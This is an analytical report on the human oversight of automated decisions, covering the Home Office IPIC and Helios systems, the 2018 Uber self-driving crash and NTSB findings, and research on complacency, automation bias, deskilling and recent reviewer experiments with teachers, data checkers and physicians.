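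The Home Office had already answered similar criticism during a dispute over the release of documents, which ended with the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). The Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff are encouraged to reject unsuitable ones, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation does not by itself trigger the action. The ICO accepted this account, but it was deciding only whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, and did not rule on whether the reviews satisfy data protection law.

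The statement about targets is also narrower than it looks. Privacy International had written of "punishing targets" and backlogs in *Automating the hostile environment*, but gave no figures. Both sides could be right, because a target for the number of cases closed favours the quicker answer even if no manager cares which answer it is.

The ICO has not published a decision on the complaint, as far as the public record shows. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported an investigation in August 2025 but quoted no statement from the ICO. Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, lists no outcome. In November 2026 an ICO spokesperson said only that it was "actively engaging" with the Home Office on immigration matters, according to Biometric Update's *ICO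 reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*. This pace is not unusual. Privacy International had raised concerns about an earlier GPS tagging pilot by August 2022, and the ICO issued its enforcement notice in March 2024, according to The Independent's *Home Office pilot that put ankle tags on migrants*. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, still lists IPIC among the tools the Home Office is testing or using.

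### What it costs to disagree

In the Polish and British systems, the form, the target and the supervisor can each make it harder for a caseworker to disagree with the computer than to agree. She might have to pick a reason from a menu, correct a second database, or explain herself to a manager. Each task looks trivial on its own, but she faces the extra work every time she rejects the computer's result, while somebody else bears the consequences when she wrongly accepts it.

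Suppose a caseworker has to close 60 files in an eight-hour day. She needs 7 minutes to read a file and accept the system's recommendation, or 22 minutes to read it and reject the recommendation. Accepting everything would take 420 of her 480 minutes. Each rejection adds 15 minutes, so she has time for four. If the system is wrong in six cases, she can reject only four of the six wrong recommendations and still meet the target, even if she spots every error and nobody has told her to agree with the system.

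Fear of blame can have a similar effect. A clerk who accepts a wrong profile can blame the computer, but if she overrides a profile and is wrong, the mistake is hers alone. If she fears her supervisor, accepting a doubtful result may be prudent even when she doesn't trust the computer.

The evidence for this explanation is uneven. In Poland it comes from research with the clerks. In Britain the training guides show the unequal effort, but nobody outside the Home Office can tell how much it affects decisions. In Michigan the agency's own accounts do not describe what an investigator risked by clearing a claimant. The better-documented problem there is that staff used the same faulty arithmetic as the machine, and less paperwork would not have fixed that.

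Helios, another Home Office system, shows how much disagreement staff can record once it is easy to do so. It is a watchlist that border officers search when people arrive in the country. When it went live in October 2024, officers could no longer get wrong records corrected in the old way, and the Home Office gave them no proper means of reporting errors. It also told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record. It introduced an online form a year later. By March 2026 staff had used the form to report more than 6,500 problems, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*. Helios does not recommend decisions as IPIC does, so the comparison is loose. Still, a manager who looked only at the number of error reports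 before the form existed would have thought the data far better than it was.

An organisation can reduce the imbalance with fairly small changes. It can set targets that allow for the extra time rejections take, and its supervisors can treat a wrong acceptance as seriously as a wrong rejection. To make the form more balanced, it can also ask for a reason on a small random sample of acceptances. A caseworker who doesn't know which files will need a reason has some cause to read them all. This seems better than asking for a reason on every acceptance, because staff would probably soon paste in a stock phrase.

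## The Uber test-car crash and the psychology of complacency

A test driver in a self-driving car can overrule it by touching the brake, whereas the caseworkers in Poland and Britain had to do extra work to disagree with a computer. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, had a clear view ahead and full power to stop the car, but she was looking down. In Baum and Laux's terms, she was a switch rather than a gate, because the car kept driving unless she acted.

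### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's sensors and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | The car's system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
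| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
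| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. As she walked across the road, it therefore kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

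Uber added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the car would not brake hard even to soften the impact. Uber also disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her path and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

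That left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash, but Vasquez had about one second. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road as the crash, one lap earlier. A television show streamed on her video service account throughout the trip.

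### How Uber supervised its operators

Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Then Uber installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler and gave both jobs to one person. This change allowed Uber to run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that the second person had been another pair of eyes and a reminder to the driver of her duties. The remaining operator also sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

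A camera in each car filmed the operator. The video was Uber's only routine way to tell whether an operator was watching the road or a phone, but supervisors rarely watched it. Between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones, and it dismissed nine of them. Because managers usually looked at the video only after somebody had reported a problem, that count is a poor measure of how common phone use was. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's video before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

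The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had not recognised this risk or taken effective steps against it. The contributing factors it listed also included Uber's poor risk assessment, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

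The complacency finding is an inference from general research, since nobody had measured how Vasquez's attention changed over her nine months in the job. The video shows her putting a phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began, so if complacency explains what she did, it had probably built up before that night. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

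After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

### Who was prosecuted, and the "moral crumple zone"

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county. That county's attorney replied in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She sent the case back and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

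Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family long before then, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Billeaud, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

The authorities said she had been looking at the television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, while she looked at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee. (She had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.) If her lawyers were right, one of Uber's work tools was distracting her from the job Uber had given her, and Uber's share of the responsibility looks larger.

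*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discussed the case before the charge. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The idea builds on the "liability sponge", but Elish puts more weight on press coverage and on how a system divides control among many people.

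One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level the operators needed to know, so they inferred it from the level in another tank, which was misleading.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its software and manufacturer. Elish notes that by the time the press reported those accidents, months of inquiry had traced the fault. In Tempe, by contrast, coverage turned to the safety driver fairly quickly, and the police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault.

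The concept fits Vasquez only in part. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked information, whereas she could see the road, had been trained on Uber's rules, and could have stopped the car. She deserves some of the blame. But Uber decided to remove the second operator, to disable the Volvo's automatic braking, and not to watch the video. It had more control over the risk than she did, and it faced no criminal charge.

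Experiments since the 1940s suggest that willpower plays only a small part in paying attention, so punishing inattentive operators is probably not a good safety measure.

### Attention declines during a long watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols seemed to miss more signals the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory and described the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one per second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which it did 12 times in each half hour of a two-hour watch. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second, and the miss rate rose only slightly after that.

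Mackworth also found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their performance. When Vasquez crashed, Uber required a break only after 4.5 hours of continuous driving. It lowered the limit to two hours after the crash, which was still four times as long as Mackworth's watching spells. However, driving a varied route is less monotonous than watching a clock.

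This decline should matter most for someone monitoring a live system, because they can't go back to a signal they missed. A loan officer with a stack of files can take a break, and the next file will still be there. A strict quota reduces that advantage.

Complacency is a separate problem. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* explains that people who work with very reliable systems tend to overestimate them and underestimate the chance of failure. Someone who trusts a system too much can neglect it from the first minute, without being tired.

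### Steady reliability and competing tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people in two experiments used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the main experiment, with 24 adults.

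Each participant steered with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while an automatic routine monitored four gauges and corrected any fault it found. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and the participant had to spot the ones the routine missed. For half the participants, the routine caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block.

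People whose automated routine kept changing soon caught more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. Those with a steady routine caught far fewer, and the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off, so both groups had to find every fault themselves. The steady-routine group improved but did not catch up.

The steady group did equally badly whether its routine caught 14 faults or 9, so the damage seems to have come from the steadiness rather than from high reliability as such. This is in tension with the NTSB's summary of the research, that the better the automation, the more complacent the operator. Other studies support the NTSB. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites one in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people working without it. The 24 participants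 in the 1992 report were also split into four subgroups of about six, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

The other finding, that people neglected the gauges only when other work competed for their attention, is more useful to anyone who organises reviews. When watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. In the 1992 version, the researchers told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel while also supervising the routine, so some of what looks like complacency may have been people following instructions.

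Many real reviewers get the same mixed message. A doctor who checks software alerts between patients has been told to supervise the software, but the rest of her work pressures her to move on to the next patient. Giving reviewers a period with no other duties should help, but it should be short, because the attention of Mackworth's participants declined even though they had only one task.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

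In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested how an item's rarity affects people's ability to find it. Participants looked for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. After many pictures without a tool, people stopped searching sooner.

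Some of those misses happened because people pressed the wrong key. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let participants correct their last answer, the effect of rarity largely disappeared. But Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder images that looked more like real luggage, and people still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves. The effect is probably real for difficult searches and smaller than first reported for easy ones.

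Fewer errors can get through even when a reviewer catches a smaller share of them. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 drafts and misses errors at the same rates as Wolfe's participants. If half the drafts are wrong, she catches 93 per cent of the 500 errors and lets 35 through. If the system improves and only ten drafts are wrong, she catches 70 per cent and lets three through. An organisation will overestimate her catch rate if it measures it during a pilot with many errors and assumes it still holds after the system has improved.

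Patrick Hall, of the George Washington University School of Business, made the same point about banks in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*: "Our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error." An organisation can plant errors so that reviewers encounter them more often.

### Omission and commission

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. *Michael is better than Mehmet* gives the standard definition, by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a recommendation that is wrong. A bank officer makes an error of omission if she overlooks a forged payslip because the software did not flag it, and an error of commission if she refuses an honest applicant because the software recommended refusal.

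Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that alerted them to events and some without. Those with the aid knew it was very reliable but not perfect, and they could also check gauges that were always right.

The aid failed to report six events. Students who had the aid responded to 59 per cent of these, compared with 97 per cent for students who watched the gauges without an aid. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. These results show that a person with an aid can miss something they would probably have caught alone. They do not show that people do worse with an aid overall, because they cover only the moments when the aid failed. Later experiments have tested whether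 teachers, physicians and data checkers make the same mistakes when AI gives them wrong answers.

Complacency research had mostly looked at people watching machines, and automation bias research at people taking advice. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. On their account the process runs roughly as follows:

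1. A person with several things to do gives less attention to the one that a reliable system already handles.
2. She gathers less information of her own about that task.
3. Usually the system is right and nothing bad happens, which teaches her that she can check even less.
4. Eventually the system fails. If it fails silently, she misses the problem. If it gives wrong advice, she follows it.

The third step explains how a conscientious person can get worse at checking without deciding to. Every uneventful day looks like evidence that the check was unnecessary, and on almost all of those days it was in fact unnecessary.

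Parasuraman and Manzey describe people who looked at information that contradicted the system and still followed the system, apparently because they did not take it in. A log showing that a reviewer opened the right document is therefore weaker evidence of attention than it seems.

They also concluded that experts are affected as well as beginners, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. If this is right, a memo asking reviewers to stay alert will achieve very little. Changing their workload or how often they encounter errors is more likely to help.

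### Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers of automated plants automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, then leave operators the parts the designers could not automate, which tend to be the hardest. Operators must also step in when the machine fails, even though they have had little practice since it took over and the situation is unusual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

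In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots misunderstood what was happening, and within minutes the aircraft crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Elish notes that two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, and that loss of skill is one proposed reason they did not follow the correct stall procedure.

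Some skills fade more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and removed the automation step by step. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position or recognising a failed instrument. This pattern is bad for reviewers, because their job is entirely mental.

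In medicine, the most discussed evidence is *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those that doctors did without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it.

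A fall of six percentage points matters because a missed adenoma can turn into a cancer. But the study compared different patients at different times and did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been busier. Three months seems short for experienced specialists to lose a skill they had practised thousands of times. Perhaps they had got used to relying on the software to show them where to look, which is closer to complacency than to lost ability and might be easier to reverse.

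A randomised experiment on learning had a similar result. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. When tested afterwards without AI, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The experiment concerns skills people never acquired rather than skills they lost. Failure to acquire skills may be the bigger problem for organisations that expect today's trainees to review AI work in ten years.

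Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", because extended use of AI wears away the abilities that oversight requires. The studies they collect vary a lot in strength. One found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this may only show that the task was easier, not that they had lost any ability. A better test would follow the same reviewers for a year or more, have some of them regularly decide cases without AI, and measure everyone's catch rate at intervals, but evidence of this kind is scarce.

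Even so, the case for regular unaided practice is fairly good, because it takes little time and the possible loss is serious. A bank could give each loan officer a few files a week without a recommendation.

### When checking pays the reviewer

Some people stop checking because it isn't worth their while. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* notes that people with a high workload often choose knowingly to rely on automation that they know is imperfect. A simple calculation illustrates why. Checking a case pays the reviewer if

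error rate × chance of finding the error × the reviewer's own loss if it passes > effort of checking.

Suppose a check takes a reviewer 2 minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors. If an error slips through, she has to redo the case and explain herself to her manager, which she would spend 60 minutes to avoid. When 5 per cent of cases are wrong, a check saves her an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes, which is more than the 2 minutes it takes. If the supplier then improves the system so that only 0.5 per cent of cases are wrong, a check still takes 2 minutes but saves her an average of only 0.24 minutes, or about 14 seconds. Checking is worth her time only when the error rate is above about 4.2 per cent.

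The numbers are invented, and reviewers don't actually do this calculation. Pride or concern for the applicant may also motivate a reviewer to check, which the formula can treat as a larger personal loss. But the formula shows how improving a system can remove the incentive to check it, even for someone who is neither tired nor biased. Her incentive depends on the error rate she believes the system has, and after months without seeing an error she may underestimate it, especially if she has missed a few.

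The calculation leaves out the harm to the applicant. Suppose a wrong refusal does the applicant harm equivalent to 2,000 minutes. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, each check prevents 0.005 × 0.8 × 2,000 = 8 minutes of harm on average, for 2 minutes of work. The check is therefore well worth doing overall, even though it isn't worthwhile for the reviewer.

An organisation could close this gap by penalising the reviewer more heavily for errors. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, her loss from an error would have to rise from 60 to 500 minutes before a 2-minute check was worthwhile. Such heavy penalties would probably encourage her to hide mistakes, or to override correct recommendations to be safe. Making the check quicker seems more promising, for instance by putting the decisive document on the first screen. So does allowing time for it, because a reviewer with a strict quota gives up something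 else for every minute she spends checking.

Sometimes checking takes too long to be worthwhile for the reviewer. In Hall's hypothetical case, an AI agent prepares loan documents in three minutes, and a person takes 11 hours to verify them. If missing an error would lose the reviewer only 60 minutes, they would be worse off checking even if every set of documents were wrong. The bank might do better to have a person prepare the documents instead.

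### Reasonable and unreasonable reductions in checking

It would be odd to watch a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 as closely as one that is right half the time. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to much of the research on complacency in their paper *Attention and Complacency* (2000). Someone with many things to watch should look at each about as often as its behaviour warrants. Even a person who does this perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to specify how often the person should have looked and find that they looked less often.

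Under the definition in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, an operator is complacent only if they monitor less than some normative rate. That rate is hard to agree on in general, but easy in Vasquez's case, because the car was in traffic, a mistake could kill someone within seconds, and her only important task was to watch. She looked down for a third of the time, which was too much by any standard.

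Office reviews are less clear-cut. A company might use AI to draft replies to customers who ask about delivery dates. If a large sample has shown that very few drafts are wrong, and a wrong date leads only to a second email, reading one draft in twenty is sensible. That would not be sensible for letters that stop someone's benefit, even at the same error rate, because the harm is greater and the recipient may never find out about the mistake.

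Reviewers can also concentrate on the cases where errors are likely. Suppose the earlier system, with its error rate of 0.5 per cent, makes nine tenths of its errors in a tenth of the cases, such as those with handwritten documents. The error rate among these is 4.5 per cent, and a check saves the reviewer 2.16 minutes on average, so checking them is worthwhile even if she considers only her own interests. She can then spend much less time on the rest. But this works only if somebody has found out where the errors are, which requires careful checks on a random sample of all the cases, including those that look safe.

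A reviewer who decides on her own to check less, because nothing has gone wrong lately, has no such evidence. She knows only about the errors she caught, so the less she checks, the better the system seems. Her employer is also at fault if it set a quota that made full checking impossible, or if it could have noticed that she was checking less but never looked.

A company that decides to check less should also record that decision. If it reads one draft in twenty and marks the other nineteen as unread, its managers know what risk they are taking and can change how many drafts they check when the system changes. If it marks all twenty as reviewed, nineteen of those reviews are nominal, even if it was sensible not to read those drafts.

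## Experiments with teachers, physicians and data checkers

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from students in simulated cockpits. Three experiments published in 2026 used tasks closer to everyday review work: teachers re-marked school exercises, online workers checked figures from company reports, and physicians classified heart sounds. The researchers planned the wrong answers in all three, so they knew which ones a reviewer should have rejected.

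### Teachers and the label on a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 working teachers in Greece to check the mark on a pupil's exercise in their own subject. The exercise had five parts, and a list stated which of them were right. The mark was always 5 out of 10. This was too harsh for the exercise that about half the teachers saw, which had four right answers and deserved 8, and too lenient for the one the others saw, which had one right answer and deserved 2. Within each group, half read that a colleague had given the mark and half that an AI system had. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

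The researchers assigned the labels at random, so teachers who saw the AI label were similar on average to those who saw the colleague label. For a given subject and direction of error, both groups looked at the same work and the same 5. If their marks differ by more than chance would produce, the label must be the cause. Comparing real AI marks with real colleagues' marks would not allow that conclusion, because an AI and a colleague would probably make different mistakes.

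When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought an AI had given it ended up 1.58 marks away from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.38 for those who thought a colleague had given it. The difference is 0.2 marks, or 14 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 22 per cent comes from a statistical model that adjusts for factors such as county, subject and age, and estimates the difference at 0.30 marks (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50).

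When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a combined analysis of both groups found that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

The effect of the label was small compared with the error that remained under either label. A teacher who left the harsh mark at 5 would be 3 marks off. When the mark carried a colleague's name, teachers removed only a little over half of that error, even though the list practically gave them the answer. They did even worse with lenient marks, though some of this may be legitimate, since a teacher might give a weak pupil credit for effort. Every teacher saw a 5 before marking the exercise, so the experiment can't show how much the suggested mark itself moved their marks towards it. It also can't show whether they deferred to the AI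 or were just more willing to correct a colleague.

The label had the largest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It added between 0.44 and 0.53 marks to the error in these groups, but its effect was close to zero among older teachers, science teachers and those less confident with technology. A school shouldn't choose its reviewers on this basis, because the confidence intervals for some of the groups overlap and the paper itself advises caution. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* nevertheless presents the differences between groups as one of the most striking results.

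The teachers rated the AI below a human colleague for ability, whether the mark was harsh or lenient. In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou said that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant.

The paper argues that strictness makes an AI look competent, and its analysis attributes about 73 per cent of the effect on harsh marks to perceived ability. This is hard to reconcile with the lower ability ratings the AI received in the same condition. The teachers also gave these ratings after entering their marks, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit those marks. The evidence that the label had an effect is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

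### Data checkers and the effort of correcting

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, chose a more routine task. They had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each screen showed a table and a claim, for example that a firm's emissions of a certain type in 2020 were 533 tonnes, and asked whether the claim was correct. Everyone saw the same ten tables. The researchers scored only the last seven, in which four figures were wrong and three were right. They varied three things at random:

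- Early errors: the first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Effort: people who rejected a figure either had to type in the correct one or could simply move on.
- Payment: half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10 per cent.

Seeing three wrong or three correct figures in a row early on made no meaningful difference to how alert people were. This is only weak evidence against complacency, because the ten tables took about nine minutes on average, less than half the time it took for complacency to show clearly in the flight simulator experiments.

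The bonus had no meaningful effect either, but someone with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence on top of a payment of £1.95. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people may already have been doing their best, in which case more money would not have helped.

Having to type in the right figure made people reject fewer figures overall. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66.

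This supports the worry about the Home Office's IPIC tool, where rejecting a recommendation usually takes more work than accepting it. It also shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of harm. If a wrong acceptance could put someone in detention and a wrong rejection only leads to a second look, catching fewer errors does more harm even when accuracy stays the same. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether each figure is right and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a figure makes no extra work for the reviewer.

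A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who liked AI least were more accurate and caught more of the errors, although they also rejected more of the correct figures. Beck and colleagues call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. They recommend measuring them and choosing a varied group of reviewers.

An employer who simply hired sceptics might be disappointed, because more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which rewarded a habit of rejecting them. Someone who rejected every figure would have scored 57 per cent, and someone who accepted every figure 43 per cent. If the system were right 95 per cent of the time, they would score 5 and 95 per cent. Sceptics might still catch more errors with such a system, but their false overrides would matter much more. The researchers also could not assign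 attitudes at random, so attitudes may be a proxy for some other trait.

Having the knowledge to recognise the error mattered far more than any of the three manipulations. People caught 82 per cent of figures with a simple slip, such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of those from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught 31 per cent when spotting the error required an understanding of the reporting rules. In one table the figure was correct, but confirming this took knowledge of two different ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21 per cent got it right, well below what guessing would achieve.

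Like the recruit who could not read the bakery's accounts, these people lacked the knowledge they needed, and they would not have learned the rules from a bonus or a better form. A log of their working time would not have revealed the problem either. They spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong figure and 55 on screens with a right one, and they averaged 55 seconds whether their own answer was right or wrong.

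### Physicians and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a system that people have reason to trust begins to fail. Of the 48 participants, whom they call physicians, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors still practising under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendations.

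The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third and none of the last. For the last ten, the sound wave shown on screen also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Because there were only two possible answers and every recommendation in the last block was wrong, this means participants rejected 58 per cent of the wrong recommendations and followed the other 42 per cent. That 42 per cent is close to the rate in older mammogram studies, where, according to *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33 to 48 per cent of cases.

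The heart sounds did not get harder to classify. Half the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these unaided judgements stayed about the same throughout. They also saw the mismatched pictures while making those judgements, so the mismatch alone doesn't explain the fall. The AI's wrong advice probably does, although the mismatch may have made people more willing to follow it.

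These reviewers provided a real check in the last block, where every answer would have been wrong without them. But in the last three blocks they did worse than they would have without the AI. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone, which was right 90 per cent of the time, because they rejected some of its correct advice.

Few participants realised that the system was failing. In an open question afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned that it had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Participants had rejected more than half of the AI's answers in the last block, so most had seen evidence of the decline but did not draw that conclusion. The subtitle of Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, describes a related difficulty, that physicians "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI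 suggestions".

This may be partly because participants doubted themselves. Their trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and their confidence in their own answers fell by about as much. Among those who judged first, confidence fell even in their unaided judgements, although these were as good as before.

A hospital therefore can't rely on its physicians to report that an AI has broken down, even if they are correcting many of its mistakes. Somebody has to count the corrections across patients and physicians. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to do this than a busy physician. This role resembles that of the independent overseer Baum and Laux propose.

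### When explanations help

A popular remedy for deference is to have the AI explain its recommendations, so that the reviewer can spot faulty reasoning. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, reviewed earlier studies and reported that explanations generally improved people's overall results but did not help them detect wrong recommendations. Both can be true because, if a system is right in nine cases out of ten, anything that persuades people to follow it will raise their average, even though they also follow it in the tenth case, when it is wrong. Some of the studies suggest that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and trust the system more, without weighing the explanation's content.

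In their own experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity of flavour. It was wrong about a quarter of the time, always because it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. For example, the list might leave out rice that was on the plate, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have seen the mistake.

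When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away picked the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people who had no AI and saw the same meals. The explanation did not protect people from the AI's mistakes, but the experiment does not show whether it made them more deferential, because every version with an AI also had an explanation.

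Results for clinicians are similar. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which a team led by Jabbour gave clinicians predictions from a systematically biased AI. The clinicians' diagnoses were 61.7 per cent accurate when the predictions came without explanations and 63.9 per cent accurate when they came with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

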